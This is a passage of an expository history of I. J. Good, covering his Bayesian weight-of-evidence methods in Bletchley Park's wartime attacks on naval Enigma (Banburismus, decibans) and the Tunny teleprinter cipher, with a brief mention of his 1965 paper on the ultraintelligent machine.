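# I. J. Good from wartime codebreaking to the ultraintelligent machine

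## Who I. J. Good was, and the probability theory his work rests on

I. J. Good (9 December 1916 – 5 April 2009), known as Jack, was a British mathematician and statistician. During the Second World War he worked on breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, at first under Alan Turing, who had worked out the basic theory of computation a few years earlier. After the war he became one of the main advocates of Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Outside statistics he is best known for a 1965 paper in which he argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, could design still better machines and so start an "intelligence explosion".

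### Life and posts

His parents, Jewish immigrants from Russian Poland, named him Isidore Jacob Gudak. The spelling "Isidore" is from Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack] (1916–2009)*, an Oxford Dictionary of National Biography entry that drew on his birth certificate; other writers use "Isadore". His father mended watches and later dealt in antique jewellery near the British Museum. According to Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, he changed his name because he disliked Isidore and because London was at one time covered in posters for a play called *The Virtuous Isidore*, a title that bothered him because his surname was Good.

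Good was a mathematical prodigy, though the evidence for his early feats is his own memory. At nine, in bed with diphtheria, he tried to write the square root of 2 as a fraction. This requires two whole numbers where the square of one is twice the square of the other. He kept missing by 1, as with 7 and 5, where 7 squared is 49 and twice 5 squared is 50. He came to suspect that no such pair existed, then proved it. The curriculum vitae that Virginia Tech (2004) hosts lists this discovery among his honours, with the remark that Good "cannot legally prove these statements but he can defend them".

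Good went from the Haberdashers' Aske's School in London to Jesus College, Cambridge. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell 2023) gives the year as 1934, but Good told Banks it was 1935. The later year is probably right, since he won his college scholarship in 1934 and took his degree in 1938. He finished a doctorate in pure mathematics in 1941, on the fractional dimensions of certain sets of numbers. His supervisors were A. S. Besicovitch and G. H. Hardy, whom Zabell calls "two of the purest of pure mathematicians". He did no graduate work in statistics. He also played a great deal of chess, perhaps too much by his own account, and was champion of Cambridgeshire in 1939.

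Chess may have helped Good get into Bletchley Park, which liked to recruit chess players. One of his interviewers, the two-time British chess champion Hugh Alexander, knew him from the London clubs and met him at the station on his first day, 27 May 1941. Good spent about two years in Hut 8, the section working on the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine. In 1943 he moved to a section under the mathematician Max Newman, which worked on breaking Tunny, the British name for a German teleprinter cipher. There he became one of the main users of Colossus, an electronic machine built for this work. For decades he could say only that he had worked in the Foreign Office. He first spoke publicly about Bletchley in 1976.

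Popular accounts muddle this period. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary film-maker Barrat gives Good's birth year as 1915 instead of 1916, sends him to "Hut 18" instead of Hut 8, and describes Colossus as the culmination of the work on Enigma, when it was used on Tunny. Barrat is worth reading for his interviews with people in Virginia who had known Good well in old age, but other sources are safer for dates and machines.

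After the war Newman took a chair at Manchester and recruited Good, who lectured there in mathematics and electronic computing from 1945 to 1948. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went to Manchester with Turing, but Good recalled that Newman hired Turing only after Good had left. His contribution to the Manchester computer is also a little unclear. Cox credits him with helping to design the Mark 1, one of the first machines to store its own program, but Good told Banks that he "didn't do much" on the project, apart from writing about 90 pages of notes.

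In 1948 he returned to secret work at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the successor to the Bletchley organisation, and stayed until 1959. He disliked lecturing, the Cold War was getting worse, and he thought he could be more use in government. He would never discuss what he did there. Around the end of that period, in 1958 or 1959, he spent a few weeks as a consultant to IBM, which asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. (Barrat puts this in 1960.) Then came a run of short appointments:

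- the Admiralty Research Laboratory, 1959–62
- the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, a research body doing partly classified work, 1962–64
- a senior research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, held jointly with the Atlas Computer Laboratory, 1964–67.

Good recalled that the Atlas was the fastest computer in the world for a few months. It was sixteen miles from Oxford, along a road he thought dangerous for an inexperienced driver, so he did most of his work in college. His paper on the ultraintelligent machine appeared during this fellowship.

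In July 1967, aged fifty, he settled at a university for the first time, as a research professor of statistics at the Virginia Polytechnic Institute in Blacksburg, now Virginia Tech. By Zabell's count, he had spent twenty of the first twenty-six years after his doctorate outside academia, most of them in defence work. He became emeritus in 1994 and kept his office. Van der Vat (2009) noted in *Irving John "Jack" Good* that his car's number plate was 007 IJG. He died in Radford, Virginia, aged 92.

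### Odds and Bayes' theorem

Almost everything Good wrote about evidence, in cipher work and in philosophy, uses one piece of arithmetic, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds.

A probability is a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Odds express the same information by dividing the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.1 is odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both, so odds of 1 to 9 are a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

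Now take a hypothesis H, which may or may not be true, and a piece of evidence E. The *prior* probability of H is its probability before the evidence is in, and the *posterior* probability is its probability afterwards. In the usual notation P(H | E) means the probability of H given that E has happened. The theorem named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister and mathematician, connects the two:

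P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the probability of seeing the evidence at all, whether H is true or not. But the same formula holds for the opposite hypothesis, "not H", with the same P(E) underneath. Dividing one equation by the other makes P(E) cancel, and what remains is the odds form of the theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

where the Bayes factor is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A factor above 1 raises the odds, and a factor below 1 lowers them. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the factor is 1 and nothing changes, however striking the evidence may look.

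Suppose a codebreaker has ten possible settings of a cipher machine, all equally likely, and only one is right. The prior odds that any given setting is right are 1 to 9. She has a test that the right setting passes 60 per cent of the time and a wrong setting passes 10 per cent of the time, so a pass has a Bayes factor of 0.6/0.1, which is 6. If she tries a setting and it passes, the posterior odds that it is right are 6 to 9, a probability of 6/15, or 0.4.

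Counting gives the same answer. In a thousand trials of this kind, the chosen setting is right about 100 times and wrong about 900 times. Sixty of the right settings and ninety of the wrong ones pass. Of the 150 that pass, 60 are right, a proportion of 0.4.

Many people expect a higher probability. The test rejects nine in ten wrong settings, but the setting that passed is still more likely wrong than right because wrong settings were so much more common to begin with. If the prior odds had been 1 to 999, the setting would have had about a 0.006 probability of being right, even after passing.

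If she runs a second test with the same pass rates, and if its result does not depend on the first once it is settled whether the setting is right, she multiplies again. Another pass takes 6 to 9 up to 36 to 9, which is 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A third takes it to 24 to 1, or 0.96. Failures count as well. A right setting fails 40 per cent of the time and a wrong one 90 per cent, so a failure has a factor of 4/9, and a setting that fails its first test drops from 1 to 9 to 4 to 81. Evidence that is feeble taken singly can add up to near certainty, and the running total shows at each stage whether it is worth going on. (Replacing the factors by their logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the quantity that Good called weight of evidence.)

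Turing arrived at this method for his own purposes, without mentioning Bayes. Good told Banks that he had asked Turing whether it wasn't really Bayes' theorem, and that Turing had answered, "I suppose so." Good pointed out that the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had already published the odds form, though without the language of odds or the idea of updating step by step. The name "Bayes factor" came later, in Good's 1958 paper.

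### Bayesians and frequentists

Nobody disputes the theorem, but statisticians have disagreed, at times bitterly, about which things have probabilities it can be applied to. Cox distinguishes three meanings of probability. It may be a physical property of a process whose results are regular in aggregate, such as coin tossing. It may be the degree of belief that a rational person ought to have, given certain information, or the degree of belief that a particular person does have, provided that person's beliefs are consistent with one another. *Frequentists* keep to the physical meaning and identify a probability with how often something happens over many repetitions. *Bayesians* allow probabilities to be degrees of belief. Good held a version of the third, personal view that left room for the other two.

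The difference matters most when the hypothesis is a one-off. A fertiliser either raises the yield of wheat or it doesn't, and the answer doesn't vary from one trial to the next. A frequentist therefore assigns no probability to the hypothesis, and asks instead how often a given test would mislead people who used it repeatedly. The 10 per cent in the cipher example is a figure of this kind because it describes the test, whereas the 0.4 describes the setting. A Bayesian wants a number like the 0.4 for the fertiliser too. To get one she needs a prior, and critics have long objected that the prior may be no more than somebody's opinion.

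The frequentist objection to prior probabilities only partly applies to codebreaking. If the enemy picks one of ten settings at random, the prior probability of 1 in 10 is a frequency, and even a strict frequentist can multiply the corresponding odds by the Bayes factor. In analysing the attack on Tunny, Zabell starts from equal prior probabilities for all the possible wheel settings and calls the assumption "not unreasonable". This makes codebreaking a very favourable case for Bayesian methods. Their success there is good evidence that the arithmetic is useful, but weaker evidence that scientists should put a number on their belief in a theory.

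Few statisticians in 1940s Britain favoured the Bayesian approach. Zabell describes it as in "near total eclipse" after attacks by R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, who between them had shaped much of modern statistics. Shiu (2024), in *The Legacy of Bletchley Park on UK Mathematics*, also says the frequentist interpretation prevailed before the war, and suggests that Good and Turing took so readily to the alternative because neither had much training in statistics. Cox adds that a theory of personal belief did not fit well with the work of British statisticians at the time, which was mainly on biological and agricultural research and the recovery of industry. Jeffreys defended a Bayesian theory of his own at Cambridge, but Good remembered that the statistician Maurice Bartlett had not wanted it taught alongside the orthodox methods. Jeffreys was also a dreadful lecturer, and Good soon stopped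 going after once counting 72 "ers" in five minutes.

Frequentist statistics dominated until the early 1990s, according to Virginia Tech. In *A Eulogy for Jack Good*, the mathematician Zeilberger (2009) called the Bayesian approach "once fringe" and gave Good part of the credit for its acceptance.

According to Zabell, Good, a pure mathematician, took up such an unpopular cause because he learned it from Turing at Bletchley. The case is strong for the statistics, since many of Good's post-war papers rework wartime results with the ciphers left out, although Good told Banks that he had read John Maynard Keynes on probability and some of Jeffreys before he got there. But Zabell traces the wartime work only into statistics and the philosophy of science, and he does not cite the paper on the ultraintelligent machine. Good did talk to Turing about machine intelligence during the war, but when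 he told Banks what had "provoked" that paper, he named the Perceptron and a book on the brain by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Barrat, who would like the codebreaking to have inspired the idea of the intelligence explosion, concedes that "no straight conceptual line" joins them.

It is unclear whether Good's work in statistics led him to the ultraintelligent machine or merely preceded it. That he did both is weak evidence of a link, because a man with his range of interests might well have written about thinking machines anyway. One passed test was weak evidence for a cipher setting for much the same reason. Better evidence would be a step in the 1965 argument that needs his theory of probability, or some indication from Good that the theory led him to the idea.

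## Weight of evidence in the attack on naval Enigma, 1941–1943

Good arrived at Bletchley on the day the Royal Navy sank the *Bismarck*, and Hugh Alexander told him at the station that they were beginning to break the German naval cipher. The codebreakers used a pencil-and-paper method of Turing's called Banburismus, which added up many clues, most of them nearly worthless on their own. Good worked on it until Hut 8 gave it up in 1943.

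### Why Hut 8 needed weak clues

An Enigma machine replaced each letter of a message with another by passing a current through three rotating wheels. At least one wheel moved at every keystroke, so the substitution kept changing. To read the day's messages, a codebreaker had to find out which wheels were in the machine and in what order, among other things. The German army and air force chose three wheels from a set of five, which allows 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 orders. The navy chose from eight, which allows 336. People at Bletchley thought the naval machine was unbreakable, and Turing later said he took it up because he could have it all to himself.

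Bletchley's electromechanical Bombe tested one wheel order at a time against a guess at part of a message's wording. Zabell puts the time for one order at about 20 minutes. A single Bombe would have needed 112 hours to test all 336 orders, and ten would have needed 11. If the guess was wrong, the codebreakers had to begin again. Banburismus was a way of finding the right-hand wheel. Knowing that wheel cut the number of orders to 7 × 6 = 42, which would take one Bombe 14 hours and ten Bombes less than an hour and a half.

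In theory, a single probability calculation could have found the day's settings, but nobody could do it directly. Turing explained the problem in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime memorandum apparently meant for newcomers, which GCHQ released in 2012 (2015 is the date of the typeset edition). He observed that if all the intercepted traffic were taken as evidence, one key would have a probability very close to 1 and the others would be virtually impossible. In practice, a codebreaker had to pick out parts of the evidence with probabilities that were easy to work out. Each part usually settled very little, so he needed many of them and a quick way to combine them.

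### The deciban

Turing's example is about a man who has died, perhaps of heart failure. He supposed that one man in five dies of it, and that we know three facts about this man. (He admitted that his figures were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".)

| Fact | Probability if heart failure | Probability if another cause | Bayes factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in his bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 8/3 | 4.3 |
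| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 12/5 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |
| All three | | | 64 | 18.1 |

Multiplying the Bayes factors gives 64. A real cipher problem might involve thousands of factors, and adding is much easier than multiplying, so Turing worked with their logarithms. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is the *weight of evidence*:

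weight of evidence = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

With base-10 logarithms, the unit is a *ban*. A *deciban* is a tenth of a ban, so the weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, three roughly double them, and one raises them by about a quarter. Negative scores count against the hypothesis.

The prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. Adding 18.1 decibans gives 12.1, which Turing converted back to odds of about 16 to 1 on. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by the factor of 64 also gives 16.

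This relies on the three facts being independent once we know the cause of death. Turing stated that assumption, but it can easily fail in his own example. A man with a slowly failing heart might well move his bed downstairs and then seldom leave it. The bed and the ground floor would then be partly the same evidence, and 18 decibans would be too many.

The deciban takes its name from Banbury, the Oxfordshire town that supplied the printed sheets for the work. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that a person can perceive directly. One deciban raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.56. He also felt that the unit would eventually improve the judgement of doctors and lawyers, though this was more a hope than a finding. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*,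 has since argued for using the same arithmetic in court, where people often confuse the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence.

### Sliding one message against another

Each naval message had its own starting position for the wheels. The operator took three letters from a book and enciphered them on the machine at a setting the whole network shared that day. The result was his starting position. He also sent the three letters, disguised by a table that replaced letters in pairs. The keys that the British captured from the German trawler *Krebs* in March 1941 let Hut 8 reconstruct these tables and recover the three letters. But without the shared daily setting, Hut 8 still couldn't tell where the wheels had started.

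But Hut 8 could compare messages. Suppose the three letters were AAA for one message and AAH for another. Both operators had enciphered these letters at the same setting, so the two machines' left-hand wheels started the messages in the same position, and so did their middle wheels. Only the right-hand wheels differed, by an unknown distance. If that distance was four places, the machine with the earlier start would reach the other's starting position after four letters, provided its middle wheel had not moved. From then on, both messages would be enciphered with the same series of substitutions. Codebreakers say that two such messages are *in depth*.

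The distance could be from 1 to 25 in either direction, so there were 50 positions to try. Clerks, most of them women, punched each message into a long Banbury sheet, which had a column of the alphabet for every letter of the message. They laid one sheet over another and slid it along. Wherever the two messages had the same letter in the same place, two holes lined up, and the clerks counted these repeats.

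Repeats are more common at the right position because some letters are more common than others. If the letters of a language have frequencies p₁ to p₂₆, two letters taken from different texts agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + p₂₆². This would be 26 × (1/26)², or 1 in 26, if all letters were equally common, but it is higher for real language. Turing's memorandum has a count of 1,000 letters of English, and the squares of the letter frequencies add up to 0.062, or 1 in 16. Zabell's figures are about 1 in 15 for English and 1 in 17 for naval Enigma messages.

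Encipherment doesn't change how often the letters of two messages in depth agree. Both letters in a given place go through the same substitution, so they match after encipherment only if they matched before. At a wrong position the two substitutions are unrelated, and the letters agree 1 time in 26.

### Scoring the repeats

These two rates are enough to calculate a simple score. A repeat has a Bayes factor of (1/17)/(1/26), which is 26/17 or 1.53, and adds 1.85 decibans. A non-repeat has a factor of (16/17)/(25/26), or 0.979, and subtracts 0.09 of a deciban.

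Suppose the two messages overlap by 100 letters, and 12 of them repeat. The repeats add about 1.85 decibans each, or 22.1 in total, and the 88 non-repeats subtract 8.2. The score is therefore about +14, which multiplies the odds by 25. Only one position in fifty is right, so if all fifty are equally likely beforehand, the prior odds are 1 to 49, or −16.9 decibans. Adding 14 leaves −2.9, which means the odds are about 2 to 1 against the alignment, a probability of 0.34 that it is right. Reaching even odds takes 17 decibans, and Hut 8 thought an alignment worth following up if it scored above that.

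For two messages with nothing known in common, the same 12 repeats would be almost useless. The wheels ran through 16,900 positions before repeating. If any given alignment has a prior probability of 1 in 16,900, its odds start at about −42 decibans, and a score of +14 raises them only to about 1 to 680.

Turing's memorandum gives an example of this from a different German cipher, which kept the letters of a message but shuffled their order by columns. When he tried to fit two columns together, an incorrect match scored 18.5 decibans. He had put the prior odds at about 100 to 1 against, so he now judged the odds to be roughly even. Most of the score came from the pair WO, which in that traffic had to follow a Z (*zwo* is a form of the German for "two"), but the message contained no Z.

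Twelve repeats is also a lucky result. A true depth of 100 letters produces about six repeats on average, which scores only +2.1 decibans. Nearly three times in ten it produces four or fewer, which counts against the right answer. Naval messages ran to 200 letters at most, so the old technique of counting single repeats was too weak here.

Turing's remedy was to give extra credit for several repeats in a row. If the word "convoy" in one message lies over "convoy" in the other, there are six successive repeats. At a wrong position, the chance of six repeats starting at any given place is 1 in 26⁶, or about 1 in 309 million. If the letters of real language were independent, three repeats in a row would occur at the right position at 1 place in 17³, or 4,913. Common short words make such runs more frequent, so assuming independence undervalues them. Every doubling of the true rate adds three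 decibans.

To estimate the true rates, Turing proposed joining a number of plain-language messages into one big circle and comparing it with itself at every offset. The counting needs some care, since a run of four repeats also contains two runs of three and three runs of two. If M(r) is the number of runs of length r, including those inside longer ones, then the number that are exactly r long is

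M(r) − 2M(r + 1) + M(r + 2)

He also assumed that whatever came after a non-repeat was independent of what came before it. The clerk could therefore split the comparison into separate runs, look up a fixed score for each run's length, add the scores, and subtract a small amount for the total overlap.

### From scores to wheels

A good score for AAA and AAH might show that the starting position for H lay four places after the one for A. Another pair of messages might place K relative to H, and so on, until Hut 8 had a chain of letters with known spacings. It did not yet know where in the alphabet the chain belonged, which left 26 possibilities.

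Two properties of Enigma helped here. It never enciphered a letter as itself, and at any one setting its substitution worked both ways, so if A became Q then Q became A. Suppose the chain contains only the link between A and H, with H four places further on. H must then become the letter four places after whatever A becomes. A cannot become A, and it cannot become D, because H would then become H. If A became H, H would become L, but it ought to become A. If A became W, H would become A, which requires A to become H. This single link therefore eliminates four of the 26 possibilities, and a long chain might leave just one.

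Once the chain was in place, the starting positions were known, and the remaining work relied on how the wheels were built. A notch on a wheel made the wheel to its left move on by one. Wheels 1 to 5 had one notch each, at Q, E, V, J and Z respectively. Wheels 6, 7 and 8 had two each, at M and Z.

Suppose the right-hand wheel started at A for one message and at H for another. If the messages are in depth from seven letters into the first, the wheel went from A to H without moving the middle wheel. That eliminates wheel 2, which has its notch at E. If they are in depth the other way round, from 19 letters into the second, the wheel went from H past the notch positions J, M, Q, V and Z without moving the middle wheel, which eliminates every wheel except wheel 2.

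The Germans presumably varied the notches to make the machine more secure. If they had put them at the same letter on every wheel, Banburismus could not have told one wheel from another. Wheels 6, 7 and 8 did have identical notches, so when one of them was on the right, Banburismus could only narrow the right-hand wheel to those three, which left 126 possible wheel orders.

Priuli and Violante (2020), in *Sulla decifratura di Enigma*, credit Bayes' theorem with a decisive role in reducing the number of keys to test. That seems fair for the choice of alignments. But the steps from the chain to the wheel are ordinary deduction, and one false link could ruin them. The scores were valuable because they showed how far to trust each link.

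### What was Turing's and what was Good's

Turing devised the basic method. Alexander, who took over Hut 8 from him, wrote in a secret history in 1945 that "if anyone was indispensable to Hut 8 it was Turing". Good, who called himself Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, credited him with the Bayesian scoring, the deciban and several results about weights of evidence, and dated all of this work to 1940 or 1941. Good named Banburismus without explaining it because it was still secret when he published this account.

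Good's best-known improvement simplified the arithmetic. When he arrived, Hut 8 was writing scores in decibans to one decimal place. He first thought of dropping the decimal point, then noticed that in half-decibans, rounded to whole numbers, most scores would be single digits. In the example with 12 repeats, the score can be calculated by adding 1.94 decibans for each repeat and subtracting 0.093 for every letter of overlap. In rounded half-decibans, each repeat adds 4 and the whole overlap subtracts 19, so the score is 48 − 19 = 29. The exact figure is 27.9 half-decibans, so the error is about half a deciban, which would seldom change anyone's mind. Good calculated that the rounding would lose little weight of evidence on average.

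Good told Banks that his suggestion to use half-decibans "must have saved half the time" spent on Banburismus. Zabell repeats the claim as fact, but cites only Good's own recollections for it. The half-deciban tables in Turing's memorandum don't rule out Good's story, because Turing may well have written the memorandum after adopting his suggestion. One of its examples gives Hitler's age as 52, which dates it to between April 1941 and April 1942, and Good started in May 1941.

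Good's other main contribution concerned the tables that disguised the three letters. Hut 8 had to find out which of the nine tables was in use. The sender wrote two three-letter groups from the book in two rows, filled the gaps with two letters of his own choosing, and used the table to replace each vertical pair. Turing had noticed that operators chose some groups more often than others, such as those at the tops of pages. (His way of estimating how common each group was became the basis of Good–Turing frequency estimation.) These preferences helped Hut 8 identify the table for a time, but operators crossed out each group after using it, so the method became less effective as the popular groups ran out.

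On a night shift Good noticed that the two extra letters were not random either, because people asked to pick a letter haphazardly have favourites. These favourites showed up with the right table, and about twenty messages were enough to identify it. That number is plausible, since starting odds of 1 to 8 are −9 decibans, and if each message favoured the right table by one deciban, twenty would bring the total to +11, or about 12 to 1 on.

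Good did not think this discovery very important until Joan Murray, who had worked with him in Hut 8, wrote to him in 1993. She told him it had become the regular way of identifying the table, because the popular groups had been used up. There is better evidence for this than for the time saved by half-decibans, since it doesn't depend on Good's word alone.

Good also refined Turing's scoring of repeats, which Alexander jokingly called ROMSING, for "Resources Of Modern Science". Shortly before leaving Hut 8, he used punched-card machinery to break an especially stubborn day's traffic in a cipher for officers, with more than 20 possible set-ups. Alexander thought the result technically interesting but not very important. Overall, he credited Good with much of "the most valuable statistical work done in the hut".

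Good's stories about Bletchley Park are often about secrecy. At a chess match a week or two before he started there, he asked Stuart Milner-Barry, another strong player, whether he was working on German ciphers. "No, my address is Room 47, Foreign Office," Milner-Barry replied. When Good arrived, he found Milner-Barry working on them in the hut next door. Some time later, Good asked Turing out of curiosity how they had discovered the wiring of the Enigma wheels, which he had no right to know. Turing supposed it was the Poles, and Good supposed that there had also been a "pinch", meaning a capture. Polish codebreakers had in fact handed over the wiring of five wheels in July 1939.

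Turing also taught Good the board game Go. Good used to visit him for a game at the Crown Inn, three miles from Bletchley Park, and eventually played well enough to give Turing a six-stone handicap. Good put this down to chess, which had trained him to work through a tree of moves and replies and judge the position at the end of each branch.

### How far a score could mislead

Before Hut 8 used Banburismus in earnest, Turing wanted to know how well it was likely to work, so he calculated the expected weight of evidence, which is the average score a true hypothesis would receive. The +2.1 decibans for a true depth of 100 letters is one such average. He also asked how widely scores would vary around the average.

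He assumed that the weight of evidence W for a true hypothesis follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root σ is the standard deviation.) If W uses natural logarithms, then

σ² = 2μ

and for a false hypothesis W is again normal, with the same variance and a mean of −μ.

Jenkins (2020), in *Using evidence to make decisions*, could not find out how Turing had proved this, but there is a short proof. Let f(w) be the distribution of W when the hypothesis is true, a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², and let g(w) be its distribution when the hypothesis is false. By definition, evidence of weight w is eʷ times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, so g(w) = e⁻ʷ f(w). If we substitute the formula for f and complete the square, g becomes a normal curve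 with variance σ² and mean μ − σ², multiplied by the constant e^(σ²/2 − μ). The total probability under g must be 1, so the constant is 1. Therefore σ² = 2μ, and the mean of g is μ − 2μ = −μ.

The standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of the mean. A test that yields 20 decibans on average, a factor of 100, has a standard deviation of about 13. When the hypothesis is true, such a test yields less than 7 decibans in its favour roughly one time in six, and counts against it about one time in fifteen. For the 100 letters in the earlier example, Turing's rule gives a standard deviation of 4.3 decibans and a direct calculation gives 4.6, both about twice the expected score. Good called the variance in radar work "disconcertingly large" and said the same was true of Banburismus.

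Jenkins found a similar scatter in a modern setting. He simulated a faint line in a spectrum a thousand times, and each time calculated the evidence for its true shape over a rival shape. The average weight of evidence corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, but individual runs ranged from evidence hardly worth mentioning to odds well over 100 to 1. An experimenter who required odds above 100 to 1 would have recognised the true shape less than 40 per cent of the time.

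Turing also noticed that the average Bayes factor for a false hypothesis is exactly 1. At a wrong alignment, 1 letter in 26 repeats and multiplies the odds by 26/17, while the other 25 multiply them by 416/425, so the average is 1/17 + 16/17 = 1. A false hypothesis can therefore reach a factor of 50 or more at most one time in 50, or the average would exceed 1. That is a strong safeguard for a single test, but a clerk had to test 49 wrong alignments for every right one, and on average almost one of those 49 could score that high.

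### Peirce, Wald and the end of Banburismus

Turing did not know that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the logarithm of the Bayes factor in 1878 and called it weight of evidence. Turing called it "decibanage". Good adopted the older name after the war and wrote about the idea for the rest of his career.

*Sequential analysis*, the practice of adding up scores as the evidence comes in and stopping when the total is decisive, also had several inventors. In its simplest form, one sets an upper and a lower limit, say +20 and −20 decibans, and collects data until the total reaches one of them, accepting the hypothesis at the upper limit and rejecting it at the lower. Abraham Wald developed the method in the United States during the war and published it in the 1940s, for uses such as deciding whether to accept a batch of manufactured goods. He set his limits according to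 how often he was willing to make each kind of mistake. This required no prior probability, so both frequentists and Bayesians could use the method. He also used the rule about the average Bayes factor in ways that, according to Good, Turing had not foreseen.

The British statistician George Barnard had the idea as well. Good told Banks that he once described the method to Barnard in confidence, at Barnard's home, while a third person was out of the room. Good did not say what it was for, but thought it might help with Barnard's war work. Barnard replied that he was already using essentially the same method to choose between batches of goods for the Ministry of Supply. Good remembered the conversation vividly for decades, partly because he had worried about breaching security, but Barnard forgot it.

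Hut 8 needed Banburismus only as long as Bombes were slow and scarce. In the spring of 1943 Britain and the United States began to produce more powerful Bombes, which could attack naval Enigma without Banburismus, and Hut 8 abandoned it that September. By Alexander's account, Good moved to Max Newman's section the same month, although Good later remembered the move first as October and then as April. Zabell thinks Good was transferred partly to bring Turing's Bayesian methods to the work on Tunny.

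## Statistics and Colossus in the attack on Tunny, 1943–1945

Good was the third codebreaker in Max Newman's section, known at Bletchley Park as the Newmanry. The first two were Newman himself and Donald Michie, a teenager with a classics scholarship who had arrived too late for a Japanese course and taken one in codebreaking instead. They worked on Tunny, a German teleprinter cipher. According to Copeland, in *Colossus*, Hitler and the German High Command relied on it more and more from 1941 to communicate with their army group commanders.

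Good, Michie and Timms (2015), in *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park*, described the attack from the inside. Their text is the *General Report on Tunny*, a secret manual of about 500 pages that Good and Michie wrote with their colleague Geoffrey Timms in the summer of 1945. (2015 is the date of the printed edition.)

### Two sets of wheels

A teleprinter sends each character as five signals, and each signal is either a 0 or a 1. A message therefore consists of five parallel channels of 0s and 1s. Tunny disguised each channel by adding digits from two wheels, under a rule that two equal digits add up to 0 and two different ones to 1:

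cipher = text + chi + psi

Adding the same digit twice changes nothing, since 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are both 0. A receiver whose wheels were in the same positions could therefore recover the text by adding the same digits again.

Each channel had its own *chi* wheel and *psi* wheel, each with a fixed pattern of 0s and 1s around the rim. The chi wheels had 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions, and moved one place with every character. Two more wheels, the motor wheels, determined whether the psi wheels all moved together or all stayed still. The twelve wheels had about 16 billion billion combinations of starting positions.

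The German designers relied on pauses in the movement of the psi wheels for security. They had rejected an earlier version in which every wheel moved regularly, because they knew it was weak. But whenever the psi wheels paused, all five psi digits stayed the same, and the British used this to attack the cipher.

### A bias in two channels

Turing had suggested looking at the changes in a stream of digits instead of the digits themselves. One writes 0 if a digit is the same as the next one and 1 if it is different. The rule for adding still works for these differences:

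difference in cipher = difference in text + difference in chi + difference in psi

During a pause the psi difference was 0 in every channel. The Germans made up for this by choosing patterns whose digits usually changed when the wheels did move. With one set of wheels from January 1945, the psi wheels moved 65 per cent of the time, and a digit changed in 77 per cent of those moves. A psi difference was therefore 1 about half the time (0.65 × 0.77 = 0.50), so a codebreaker who looked at a single channel saw nothing unusual.

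In November 1942 the mathematician William Tutte thought of adding together the differences in the first two channels. The sum is 0 if both digits change or if neither does. During a pause neither psi digit changes. When the wheels move, both change with probability 0.77², and neither changes with probability 0.23². The sum for the psi wheels is therefore 0 with probability

0.35 + 0.65 × (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.77

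German text has a bias of its own, because some pairs of characters are so common. Good and colleagues printed the letter counts for a message of 3,200 characters sent on those January wheels. In that message the two-channel sum was 0 about 60 per cent of the time for the text and 78 per cent for the psi wheels. Adding the two streams together weakens the bias, since the result is 0 only if both are 0 or both are 1:

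0.78 × 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.40 = 0.56

The combined stream contains 1,768 zeros, or 55 per cent. Zabell, who contributed an essay to the 2015 edition, takes 55 per cent as the figure for a favourable message.

### Trying the settings

The chi wheels still hid this bias, but only the first two affected the first two channels. Those two wheels had 41 × 31 = 1,271 possible settings, against 22 million for all five. If a codebreaker knew the patterns on the wheels, he could try each setting by adding the chi differences to the cipher differences and counting the zeros. At the right setting the chi digits cancel out and 55 per cent of the results are 0, compared with about half at a wrong setting.

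In 10,000 characters, a wrong setting scores about 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. The right setting scores about 5,500, ten standard deviations higher. If the codebreaker sets the threshold at 5,250, a wrong setting has less than one chance in three and a half million of exceeding it, so even 1,270 wrong settings are very unlikely to produce a false alarm.

Shorter messages were much harder. In a message of 1,000 characters, the right setting scores about 550 and a wrong one about 500, with a standard deviation of 16. A threshold of 525 lets through more than 60 wrong settings. Raising it to 550 still lets through about one and misses the right setting half the time. The usual tape had about 3,000 characters. Whether that was enough depended on how often the psi wheels paused, because more pauses meant a stronger bias. Good and his colleagues put the minimum at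 between 1,200 and 6,200 characters, and warned that these figures were very rough.

After setting the first two chi wheels, the codebreaker set the other three in a similar way, using other combinations of channels. This left a stream that contained only text and psi, which went to Major Tester's section, the Testery, where codebreakers finished the job by hand, using their knowledge of German. A full stop took four characters on a teleprinter, and experienced codebreakers knew at sight that the letters JNKH were probably a full stop enciphered while the psi wheels were standing still.

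### What a high score was worth

In its early days the Newmanry overrated some of its scores. Suppose the best of the 1,271 settings scores four standard deviations above chance and no other setting scores nearly as high. Good and colleagues put the odds that this setting is right at about 3 to 1. A wrong setting scores that well about once in 30,000 tries, and 30,000 divided by 1,271 is nearly 24. Concluding from this that the odds are about 23 to 1 is the mistake they called "the statistician's fallacy".

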